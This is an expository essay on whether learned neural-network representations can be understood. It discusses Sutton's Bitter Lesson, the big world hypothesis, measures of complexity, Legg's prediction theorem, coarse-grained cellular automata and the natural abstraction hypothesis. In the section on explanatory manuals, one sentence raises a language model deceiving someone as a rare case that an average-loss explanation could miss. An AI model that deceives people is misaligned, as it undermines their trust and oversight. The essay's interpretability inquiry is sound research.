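# Is the world too complex for learned representations of it to be understood?

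## What is the dispute about?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a training procedure set, and only slightly on rules that a programmer wrote. A network that handles photographs or text well must carry some information about what the photographs show or what the text is about. Nobody wrote that information down in readable form, and researchers disagree about whether people can recover it. Some hold that the world is so complex that any good internal picture of it will also be too complex for people to follow. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards), put this view bluntly in a single paragraph in 2019. Others hold that the world has enough simple structure for people to understand such a picture, and even to predict how it changes as the network learns.

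### A street scene inside a network

Suppose a network receives a picture from a camera on a car and outputs one of two commands, brake or drive on. The picture is a long list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The network multiplies these by other numbers, adds up the products, and puts each sum through a simple fixed function. The results form a new list, which the next layer treats the same way, with its own multipliers. At the end two numbers remain, and the larger one determines the command.

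The multipliers are the network's parameters, or weights, and they stay the same from one picture to the next. The intermediate results are its activations, which differ with every picture. Training sets the parameters, which start out random. An algorithm compares the network's command with the correct one for a given picture, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this for perhaps millions of pictures. Engineers choose the algorithm, the pictures and the layout of the layers, but not what any single parameter ends up doing.

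A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a trained network encodes something about its input or the world. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "there is a pedestrian on the left" or "the road is wet". Features often correspond to directions. If a layer has a thousand activations, each picture is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the points for wet streets may all lie further in one direction than the points for dry streets. World-model is a broader term for the part of a system's knowledge that lets it predict how the world is and how it changes, for instance that a child may run after a ball that rolls out between parked cars.

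One way to find out what a network encodes is to use a linear probe. Researchers record the network's activations for many pictures in which they already know, say, the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and then train a simple predictor (a weighted sum) to estimate that distance from the activations. If the probe works on new pictures, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with a causal intervention. They change the activations partway through the computation, for example by pushing them along the supposed "pedestrian" direction while the picture shows an empty street, and check whether the command switches to "brake" as the explanation predicts.

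Both methods require a guess about what to look for. A sparse autoencoder requires less guessing. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, say twenty out of fifty thousand. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it. One feature may respond to zebra crossings, and another to a mixture of things that nobody has a word for.

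### What Sutton wrote

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws two lessons from seventy years of AI research. Most of the essay argues that search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of the subject. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on the special structure of chess, and a similar shift followed in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds back progress.

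The 1997 chess program does not fit Sutton's account entirely. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that the program evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but did so using roughly 8,000 features, many of them taken from deep expert knowledge of the game. AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone and learned chess by self-play, fits the account much better, but it came two decades later, and Nielsen complains that Sutton uses the word "ultimately" in his thesis without indicating when.

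The argument about understanding starts from the essay's last paragraph, and Nielsen's complaint does not apply to it. Sutton there calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, including simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. (A symmetry is a change that leaves what matters the same. For example, a pedestrian remains a pedestrian when the camera turns and the figure moves from the left of the picture to the right.) He writes that all of these belong to the "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex, outside world". Because he thinks their complexity is endless, he wants engineers to leave them out of the design and build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

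So Sutton gives an instruction about design in this passage and supports it with a claim about the world. For the street network, the instruction means that engineers should not build in a module that divides the scene into cars, people and kerbs, but should let the learning algorithm find whatever division works. Someone can fully accept this and still examine the trained network to see which division it found. Sutton's advice to stop seeking simple ways to think about the contents of minds goes further and applies directly to anyone who studies trained networks, but he gives no separate argument for it.

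He also makes two concessions that fit poorly with the word "irredeemably". First, he says the learning methods must be able to find "good approximations". An approximation leaves out detail, so a mind full of good approximations could be much simpler than the world. Second, he says modern computer-vision networks keep the notions of convolution (applying the same small detector at every position in the picture) and "certain kinds of invariances". Those are built-in symmetries, and physicists such as Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, want more of them.

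### Three claims that run together

People who cite the passage against attempts to understand networks tend to treat three claims as one: the world is complex, so representations of it must be complex, so people cannot understand them. Neither of the first two claims guarantees the next.

A learned representation may be much simpler than the world it represents. A real street contains the rust on every drainpipe, the movement of every leaf and the private plans of everyone on the pavement. A network that only has to choose between braking and driving on may need little more than the distance and speed of whatever is in its path and the grip of the road. Training does not reward it for encoding rust. The gap in complexity presumably narrows as a network takes on more tasks, because more of the street's details become relevant, but how fast it narrows is an empirical question.

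It also doesn't follow that nobody can understand a complex representation, because "complex" can mean either that it has many parts or that the parts are entangled. A national railway timetable is too long for anyone to memorise, but people understand it because each line makes sense alone and the lines combine by an obvious rule. Similarly, if the street network encoded a hundred thousand features, each with a meaning that a person could state and a limited effect on the others, a researcher could still explain why it braked. This becomes difficult when the meaning of each feature depends on the values of most of the others.

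Simple things can also be hard to understand. A ten-letter message in cipher is short, but nobody can read it without the key. So if researchers can't understand a network, the reason may be that the world is too complex, or that they lack the right tool.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton has since restated his view of the world as the big world hypothesis, in work with his former student Khurram Javed, who presented it at the University of Alberta in March 2023. As summarised by Amii (2023), the Alberta institute that hosted the talk, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent cannot represent the best possible policy (its rule for choosing actions) even with infinite data. This claim about relative size is easier to examine than the one in Sutton's 2019 essay, which called the world complex without saying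 compared with what.

Javed and Sutton (2024) argue that the world becomes more complex as more computing power becomes available for larger models, according to Jeen's *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This is their answer to the objection that computers keep getting more powerful.

An older argument for the same conclusion does not depend on trends in hardware. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that an agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, and that model would be as big as the whole agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of reasoning mathematically. Its environment is an unbounded process that can carry out any computation, and every location in it obeys the same local rule. An agent is a finite patch of that environment,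 with an edge where inputs arrive and outputs leave. However large the patch is, it has less capacity than the environment that contains it.

That conclusion depends heavily on the set-up, which defines the environment as unbounded. Lewandowski and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. That rule can be written in a few lines, so a world can be bigger than every agent inside it and still follow a very simple rule. The argument from self-reference has a similar weakness. It assumes that a detailed model needs roughly as much space as the thing it models, but when a thing repeats itself, as a fractal does, a small part can be enough to describe the whole. A world's size limits how much of it an agent can represent without determining how orderly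 that part will be.

Sutton gave the most recent version of the hypothesis in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He said the world is "massively more complex than your mind, than any agent", and called this obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that two of the largest systems in existence could never model each other, because they are equally complex. Sutton concluded that every agent has to live with severe approximations and keep learning to tune them to the part of the world it is in. He therefore objects to today's large language models (LLMs, networks trained to predict text), because their weights stop changing once training ends. Javed granted that new text still changes an LLM's activations.

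An agent of the kind that Sutton and Javed want would keep revising its parameters for as long as it ran, so an explanation of its representations might go out of date unless the changes followed a pattern that people could predict. Its abstractions could also be hard for an outsider to recognise, even if they were quite simple. Sutton said in the interview that "no one can say what the right abstractions are", because they depend on the world the agent is in. Javed compared them to the private terms that elite athletes invent for very specific things they do with their bodies, though some of those things never get a name.

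### Two readings, and a reply from robotics

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, separates a "soft" reading of the bitter lesson from a "hard" one. On the soft reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. On the hard reading, scale is all you need. She doubts that many researchers in language processing seriously hold the hard reading, and she argues that even the soft one fits language models badly. A chess program can generate its own games, whereas people had to write every text that a language model learns from. In her view, text generated by another model does not remove this dependence, because it can improve form but cannot supply new facts, as she says in her conference slides. Sutton partly agrees. In the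 2026 interview, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they scaled enormously with computation and then reached the limit of the text available on the internet.

Both readings are about what makes systems perform well, and someone could hold either without a view on whether a trained network's contents can be understood. Rogers's point about data may still bear on that question. If a language model's knowledge comes from what people wrote, its features have some chance of matching concepts people already use. This is less likely for an agent that learned alone from its own sensors. Rogers does not draw that inference, and it would need testing.

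Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that large training sets and carefully designed network layouts only move human ingenuity elsewhere. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI then succeeds without that ingenuity. His example was a driving network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error he blamed on the lack of any built-in way to recognise a surface's true colour.

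### The main camps

Sutton and Javed, with others who accept the big world hypothesis, expect learned knowledge to remain a very rough approximation that keeps changing, and they focus on the learning methods. Jeen contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that larger models with more tasks to solve have fewer workable solutions available and so tend to converge on the same one. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis claim that a few variables can summarise the world well and that many kinds of mind will use the same summaries. Wolfram takes an intermediate position in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*. He argues that much of the world is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the outcome faster than by running every step, and that concepts belong to the pockets where shortcuts exist. Interpretability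 researchers apply probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders to trained networks and treat the readability of each network as an empirical question. A smaller group would avoid the need to read networks, and one such proposal, *Research Agenda*, describes a process that would produce a world-model in explicit symbols.

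## What does it mean to call the world complex?

Sutton's essay contains no measure of complexity, and the big world hypothesis compares only sizes. Mathematicians and physicists use several measures of complexity, which give different results even for ordinary things. By one measure, a record of a million coin flips is as complex as anything of its length, and by another it is almost trivial. The claim that the world is too complex to understand therefore means little without a specified measure.

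### Four measures

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing an outcome. If outcome x has probability P(x), its surprise is log₂ 1/P(x) bits, and the entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes. One fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a million flips have a million bits. Entropy is a property of the source and doesn't measure patterns in a particular result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run of all ones has the same probability as an irregular run of the same length, so the two are equally surprising.

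The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. A very short program can output a million ones, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list itself. Fewer than one such list in a million can be shortened by even 20 bits. The measure ignores running time, so a program that would run for longer than the age of the universe counts the same as a fast one of the same length.

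It also has a limit that matters for Sutton's word "irredeemably". Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any formal system of mathematics there is a length L such that the system contains no proof that any particular string has complexity above L, although nearly all long strings do. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas frontier AI models have encoded terabytes. So nobody will ever prove that the weights of a particular large network have no short description.

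Computational irreducibility concerns the time it takes to work out what a process will do. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to running it step by step, which Wolfram thinks is true of much of the world. Even a process with a very short rule can be irreducible. The fourth measure is the length of an explanation that a person could use, which depends on what the person already knows and wants to do.

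The table below compares four objects. One is rule 110, a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. Rule 110 has a single row of cells and can carry out any computation.

| | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Computational irreducibility | Explanation a person could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million coin flips | A million bits, the maximum | Almost certainly about a million bits | Does not apply, since no known rule produces the flips | One sentence for the statistics, the whole list for the exact flips |
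| The first million digits of pi | Zero, since only one outcome is possible | Very low | Unproven; with known methods, later digits take more work | A definition and a formula |
| A million steps of rule 110 from a simple first row | Zero, for the same reason | Very low | Irreducible | One line for the rule, a long catalogue for the patterns it makes |
| Wikipedia | Depends on what else its editors might have written | High, though below its raw size | Does not apply, since no known rule generates it | Very long as a whole, short for most single questions |

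Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity give their highest scores to noise, which contains nothing to learn.

### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that separates structure from noise, which they call epiplexity. It starts from a time limit T. Among all programs that can assign a probability to the data X within that limit, it selects the program P with the smallest total of

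|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of additional bits needed to specify the data, given the program. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the sum is minimized by a tiny program that assigns every result the same probability.

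The time limit can make a simple object count as almost completely random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string. The string's Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are at most about the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer with a realistic time limit and no seed, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly maximal and its epiplexity nearly constant. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a 2026 paper on AI in fundamental physics, makes the general point that, for all learners with limited computation, how much information is usable depends on the observer.

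Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the two quantities from the training runs. Their cruder method measures the area between the network's error curve and its final error level. The more rigorous one counts the bits needed to describe a run in which a student network learns from a teacher. The crude estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets alike, so they are better for ranking datasets than for measuring how much structure each one holds. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method gives a quick-to-compute signal for each batch of data that a training procedure could use directly.

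English web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs, in estimates that used networks of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The photographs held the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, such as exact pixel values. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total in all three. An extrapolation to 10²⁵ operations also put text first and images last. The ranking depends partly on format, since recoding the images into larger visual units raised their epiplexity considerably. Even so, the estimates support the idea that a network can leave out most of what a camera records.

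Finzi and colleagues also ran experiments that give Sutton some support. They trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of an automaton. Rule 15 produced almost no structure or apparent randomness, rule 30 produced only apparent randomness, and rule 54 produced a good deal of structure, although all three rules are equally short. In another test with rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as they were given more compute, probably by learning how moving patterns travel and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had found the short rule.

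An observer who lacks the compute to run a simple rule may therefore need a description longer than the rule. This makes the Game of Life less reassuring than it seemed, since a short law of nature is little help to an agent that cannot simulate it. Finzi and colleagues suspect that natural data is like this. A simulation of basic physics might be a much shorter model of the data, but probably no physically possible observer could run it. Epiplexity still measures only the amount of structure, so a thousand independent facts and a thousand interdependent ones could score the same.

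### Why a strong predictor cannot be short

A theorem about prediction seems to favour Sutton more directly. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next bit. A predictor masters a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data, and considers only sequences that some program can generate. The proof takes four steps.

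1. Take any predictor p and build a sequence against it. Let the first bit be the opposite of p's first guess, show p that bit, let the second bit be the opposite of its next guess, and continue forever. Since p gets every bit wrong, it never masters this sequence.
2. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few lines that run p and flip its guess. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most that of p plus a constant c, which is the same for every p.
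3. Suppose that p masters every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not master the one built against it, so that sequence must have complexity above n.
4. It follows that n is less than the complexity of p plus c. The complexity of p is thus greater than n − c.

Guessing with probabilities doesn't help the predictor, because the construction can always choose the bit to which p assigns the lower probability. Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact, since some predictor with complexity only slightly above n learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n.

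The theorem concerns mastering all sequences up to a given complexity, including those constructed to defeat the predictor. On particular sequences, a predictor can do far better than its size suggests. For example, one that always guesses zero will master a sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros. A street has no mechanism that reads a car's predictions and does the opposite. Other agents might do this if they could model the predictor well enough, which fits Sutton's view that other agents are a large part of what makes the world so complex.

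Legg adds that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. But engineers and biologists understand a great deal that they have never proved.

### Can something complex still be easy to navigate?

Thane Ruthenis made the proposal for a world-model in explicit symbols mentioned at the end of the previous section, and develops it over several posts in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. A commenter objected that Legg's theorem makes a model that is both powerful and easy to read unlikely, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Ruthenis replied that the theorem concerns only Kolmogorov complexity, and that an object can have a lot of it without being a monolithic mess. Wikipedia is far too large for anyone to remember, but people use it easily because its structure lets them find the part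 they need. He thinks the world's complexity can be divided up in a similar way.

Legg's proof supports the first half of this reply. The nearly minimal predictor contains one long number, h, which counts the programs of length n or less that generate an endless sequence. To guess the next bit, the predictor runs all programs of length n or less side by side until h of them have printed enough bits. It then finds one whose output matches the sequence so far and copies its next bit. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in h, and a reader can follow the method without knowing h's value. Nobody could run this predictor in practice, but it shows that the theorem allows a powerful predictor to have an intelligible design.

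The Wikipedia example gives less support to the second half. Wikipedia's editors wrote for human readers and added titles, links and summaries, whereas ordinary training does not reward a network for being easy to browse. Encrypting all of Wikipedia would hardly change its Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and the key could convert either version into the other, but nobody without the key could look anything up. Kolmogorov complexity therefore cannot settle whether a network is more like the readable version or the encrypted one, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

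### Irreducible processes with predictable parts

Stephen Wolfram studied the simplest cellular automata, in which each cell in a single row is black or white and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules settle down or repeat, while others look random or produce moving structures that interact in complicated ways. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the rules that look random or produce moving structures are irreducible. He argued that irreducibility explains why physicists struggle with complex systems.

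Park suggests that an AI agent and its environment may together form an irreducible system, which would explain why it is hard to make consistently accurate predictions from models of the agent's internal mechanisms. If so, the most efficient way to learn what the agent will do is generally to run it in that environment. But he allows that coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions.

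In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much coarse-graining can achieve. They divided a row of cells into blocks of equal size and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, which discards information. They then looked for a rule for the coarse cells that matched the original rule exactly. Running the original rule and then coarse-graining the result had to give the same row as coarse-graining the first row and then running the coarse rule, for every possible first row.

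Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld made a coarse version of it by replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in the pair. This version no longer records where each car is within its pair, but it still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions for 240 of the 256 rules, including some of every kind. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped forms. They suspect that they lacked the computing power to find coarse versions of these.

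The details that a coarse version discards sometimes make no difference to the long-run behaviour and sometimes matter a great deal. Rule 146, for example, looks random. But when each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only if all three were black, the result is rule 128, in which black regions shrink at a steady rate. Rule 128 predicts the decay of wide black regions exactly but gives no information about anything narrower, even though a small change at that scale can spread through the original row without limit.

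The count of 240 overstates the result, because it includes many rules that were already simple and some whose coarse versions predict very little. Rule 110 was, to Israeli and Goldenfeld's knowledge, the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible. One of its coarse versions is rule 0, in which everything turns white after one step, and this predicts only that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start. In their shorter paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they call this prediction trivial, but still conclude that irreducibility "is not a good measure of physical complexity". An automaton with 14 colours, also capable of any computation, has a more informative coarse version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure. However, its inventors had left part of its rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled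 the gaps in a way that made this coarse version possible.

The experiments on epiplexity partly check these results. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse version of rule 30, and the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained also failed on it. The shorter paper mentions only the trivial rule 0 as a coarse version of rule 54, yet the networks found plenty of structure in rule 54. This is probably because Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement, whereas a network benefits from any shortcut that is usually right. Their method may therefore miss many simple summaries that a learning system could use.

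### How much does a manual of a given size explain?

None of the formal measures captures how much a person would have to read. A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed one that does, in a discussion under the post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*. John Wentworth, who researches natural abstractions, had written in the same discussion that people who look inside neural networks keep finding a lot of fairly simple structure, though often not the structure they expected. The commenter's experience was different, and they asked what "simple" meant.

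The commenter suggested measuring how much of a network's performance people can explain with a manual of a given length, though they called the proposal half-baked. In their invented example, a language model with 100 billion parameters has a loss of 2 nats, and a 300-kilobyte manual accounts for a loss of 2.5. Loss is the model's average surprise at the next piece of text, measured here in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among roughly seven equally likely continuations, and 2.5 nats to choosing among twelve. The manual would be about as long as a short book. The parameters would fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, though that doesn't show how much information they store.

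The proposal replaces a yes-or-no question with a curve showing how much performance people can account for as the manual gets longer. It also takes the human reader into account. The commenter expected networks to need longer manuals wherever they use concepts that are awkward to express in human terms, and warned that irreducible complexity might make it hard to write a useful manual at all.

But average loss may be the wrong thing to explain. Much of a language model's success comes from predicting common words, spelling and grammar, so a short manual on those could account for a large share of its performance. The manual could still leave out how the model solves a rare mathematical problem or what leads it to deceive someone, because these cases hardly affect the average. A manual for the street network could likewise explain thousands of ordinary drives and omit the one in which a child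 runs into the road.

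## Why might the world be simple enough to summarise?

A short summary of what a network knows is more plausible if the world itself can be summarised briefly. In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, with strong interactions within each part and weak ones between parts. One of his examples was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to match. Temperatures in one room over the next hour can therefore be predicted without considering the rest of the building, and predicting the whole building over several days requires only the average temperature of each room.

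John Wentworth described a similar view in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, in which things interact a lot within a chunk and little with things outside it. He considers it a separate question whether a mind's internal organisation reflects those chunks.

### Short laws

The laws of physics are short, given how much they govern. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, asked how networks of practical size can approximate useful functions when the possible functions vastly outnumber the possible networks. They argued that the useful functions often belong to a tiny class, because physical systems tend to have symmetry, locality and a few other simplifying properties.

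These properties greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to describe a grid of 100 by 100 small magnets, each pointing up or down. Listing the probability of every arrangement would take 2 to the power of 10,000 entries, a number with more than 3,000 digits. If the logarithm of the probability is a polynomial of order two, with terms only for single magnets and pairs, about 50 million numbers are enough. If the law is also local, so that only neighbouring magnets affect each other, about 30,000 remain. If it is also symmetric, meaning the same at every place and in both directions, only two remain, one for single magnets and one for neighbouring pairs.

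Lin and colleagues add that nature often builds things in stages, which favours networks with many layers. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers, or about a million neurons for 20 numbers. A deeper network can multiply the numbers in pairs and then multiply the products, which takes 19 multiplications.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues against this account that the low polynomial order of the laws of physics doesn't explain how a network finds the functions that matter for vision, which take pixels as input and recognise things on the scale of dogs. Human vision, too, relies on statistical relations among many points at once. This is a good objection. A short law can also be irreducible, as rule 110 is, so the case that the world is simple enough to summarise needs a further argument that the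 law's consequences have short summaries.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis concerns those summaries. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later criticised Wentworth's mathematics, explains its appeal with a box of gas. Suppose someone numbers the particles and asks how fast particle 57 will be moving after a long time. An observer who knew the starting conditions with extreme precision and could simulate every collision could answer. All other observers, however clever, can only give a standard spread of likely speeds that depends on the average energy per particle. A mind somewhat smarter than a physicist could do no better, because no concept between energy and the full simulation improves the prediction. The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are less tidy summaries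 of the same kind.

The hypothesis combines several claims. Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), separate them, and a person could accept some and reject others:

- The world abstracts well. Engineers can usually predict what a computer will do from the voltages on its chips almost as well as from the motion of all its electrons.
- Many kinds of mind draw on the same small stock of information. One observer of a turning gear may track its speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.
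- The stock consists of fairly distinct items. Speed and temperature are both in it, but the endless possible mixtures of the two, such as speed squared times temperature, are not.
- A sufficiently general learner can acquire any item. Someone who has never seen snow forms the concept after a few encounters.
- People and trained networks are both learners of this kind.
- Natural abstractions depend only on redundant information, which an observer could recover from many different places. For example, any small patch of the gear reveals how fast the whole gear turns.

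The claim that the items are distinct is important for interpreting a network. If the stock of items were continuous, a network could learn a mixture of speed and temperature that worked well but that people had never needed a word for.

### Two conditions on a shared concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn the claim about redundancy into a definition. A latent variable is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

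Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

To an observer who already knows Λ, X₁ then gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy requires each observation to be enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any large enough chunk of the gas, and once an observer knows the temperature, knowing the detailed motion in one chunk barely helps them predict the motion in a distant one.

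Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and someone flips it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. A person who doesn't know the bias can learn about X₂ from X₁, since 304 heads in X₁ suggest about 300 in X₂. A person who already knows the bias learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

The coin's bias meets the redundancy condition only approximately. The share of heads in 500 flips has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.02, so either half alone gives the bias to within about 0.02. For example, the estimate might be 0.608 from the first half and 0.592 from the second. The full record of the flips contains about 970 bits, nearly all of which concern the order of heads and tails. Specifying the bias to within 0.02 takes about five bits, which is all the information one half can provide about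 the other.

Both conditions are hard to satisfy exactly at the same time. Neither half of the flips determines the third decimal place of the bias, so the exact bias isn't redundant. Rounding it to the nearest tenth makes the two halves agree more often, but it weakens mediation, because a first half with 63% heads still suggests more heads in the second half than one with 57%, although both round to 0.6.

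The result also depends on how the observer divides up the flips. A single flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 1,000 separate flips. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the same problem with 1,000 rolls of a die, and expect much better error bounds if the rolls are divided into two groups of 500.

### When can one mind translate another's concepts?

Their central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. The exact case has a short proof. Let M be the mediator and R the redundant variable, and suppose that someone who knew M still couldn't tell whether R was red or blue. The observations X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so X₁ would sometimes indicate red while X₂ indicated blue. But they always indicate the same value of R, so M must determine R.

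The theorem allows for small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was initially equally likely, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

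Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two imagined minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Both variables are mediators. If Alice's is also redundant, it must be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. In the coin example, Alice might think about the bias, while Bob has no concept of bias and remembers only the number of heads in the first half. Bob's count is also a mediator, and Alice can estimate the bias by dividing it by 500.

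Natural latents are the only variables for which Alice has this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each mediates between the two. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice is a researcher and Bob is a network, the theorem gives conditions under which the network's internal state must contain the researcher's concept. But a state can contain a concept and still be hard to understand. For example, a network that stored the raw pixels of a street would contain the position of every pedestrian, but not in a form that is easy to understand.

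Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect natural latents inside capable minds. A natural latent carries the least information of any mediator, so a system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel will tend to use it. It also carries the most information of any redundant variable, which suits a system that must keep working when one of its inputs fails. They present both reasons as intuitions rather than theorems.

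The theorem also doesn't establish how often natural latents exist. For example, a fair coin flip and a report of it that is wrong one time in ten share information, but they have no exact natural latent, because neither determines anything about the other with certainty. The best obvious candidate, the flip itself, fails the redundancy condition because the report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flip.

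Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent to exist where part of a system's state changes much more slowly than the rest, so that over some period the slow part stays the same while the rest gets scrambled. Simon's building fits this description, because after a few hours each room's average temperature has hardly changed, while the temperature differences between its cubicles have disappeared. So near-decomposability is the sort of structure that should produce natural latents, but how much of the world has it is an open question.

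### An argument from human understanding

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* argues that people's success in understanding the world is good evidence that it can be summarised. Human working memory is very limited, yet people understand organisms, economies and large computer programs. They do this by chunking, which means breaking a system into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. They also work from the general to the specific. To predict how an international crisis will affect an acquaintance's job, they consider the economy, then the acquaintance's employer, then the job itself, and ignore every other company. Each step is simple for someone who has taken the steps before it. Ruthenis concludes that the success of these methods can't just be a quirk of human minds, and that the universe itself must be "well-abstracting".

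People's success with chunking is good evidence that a large part of the world divides up this way, since nobody could build a working aircraft or vaccine from chunks that had no basis in reality. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because people mostly notice and write about the things they manage to chunk. Simon warned that complex systems without such a structure might largely escape human observation and understanding. People also know things they can't break down into parts, such as how to recognise a face. Ruthenis accepts that some of a person's world-model may be accessible only to intuition, but thinks the whole is "symbolic enough" for his purposes.

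He has a more theoretical argument as well, which starts from compression. If two variables X and Y share information, separate descriptions of them repeat the shared part:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H is entropy and I(X; Y) is the shared information. A high-level variable can state the shared part once. Ruthenis therefore expected the shortest complete description of the universe to be a layered one, with particles at the bottom and things like cells and populations above them.

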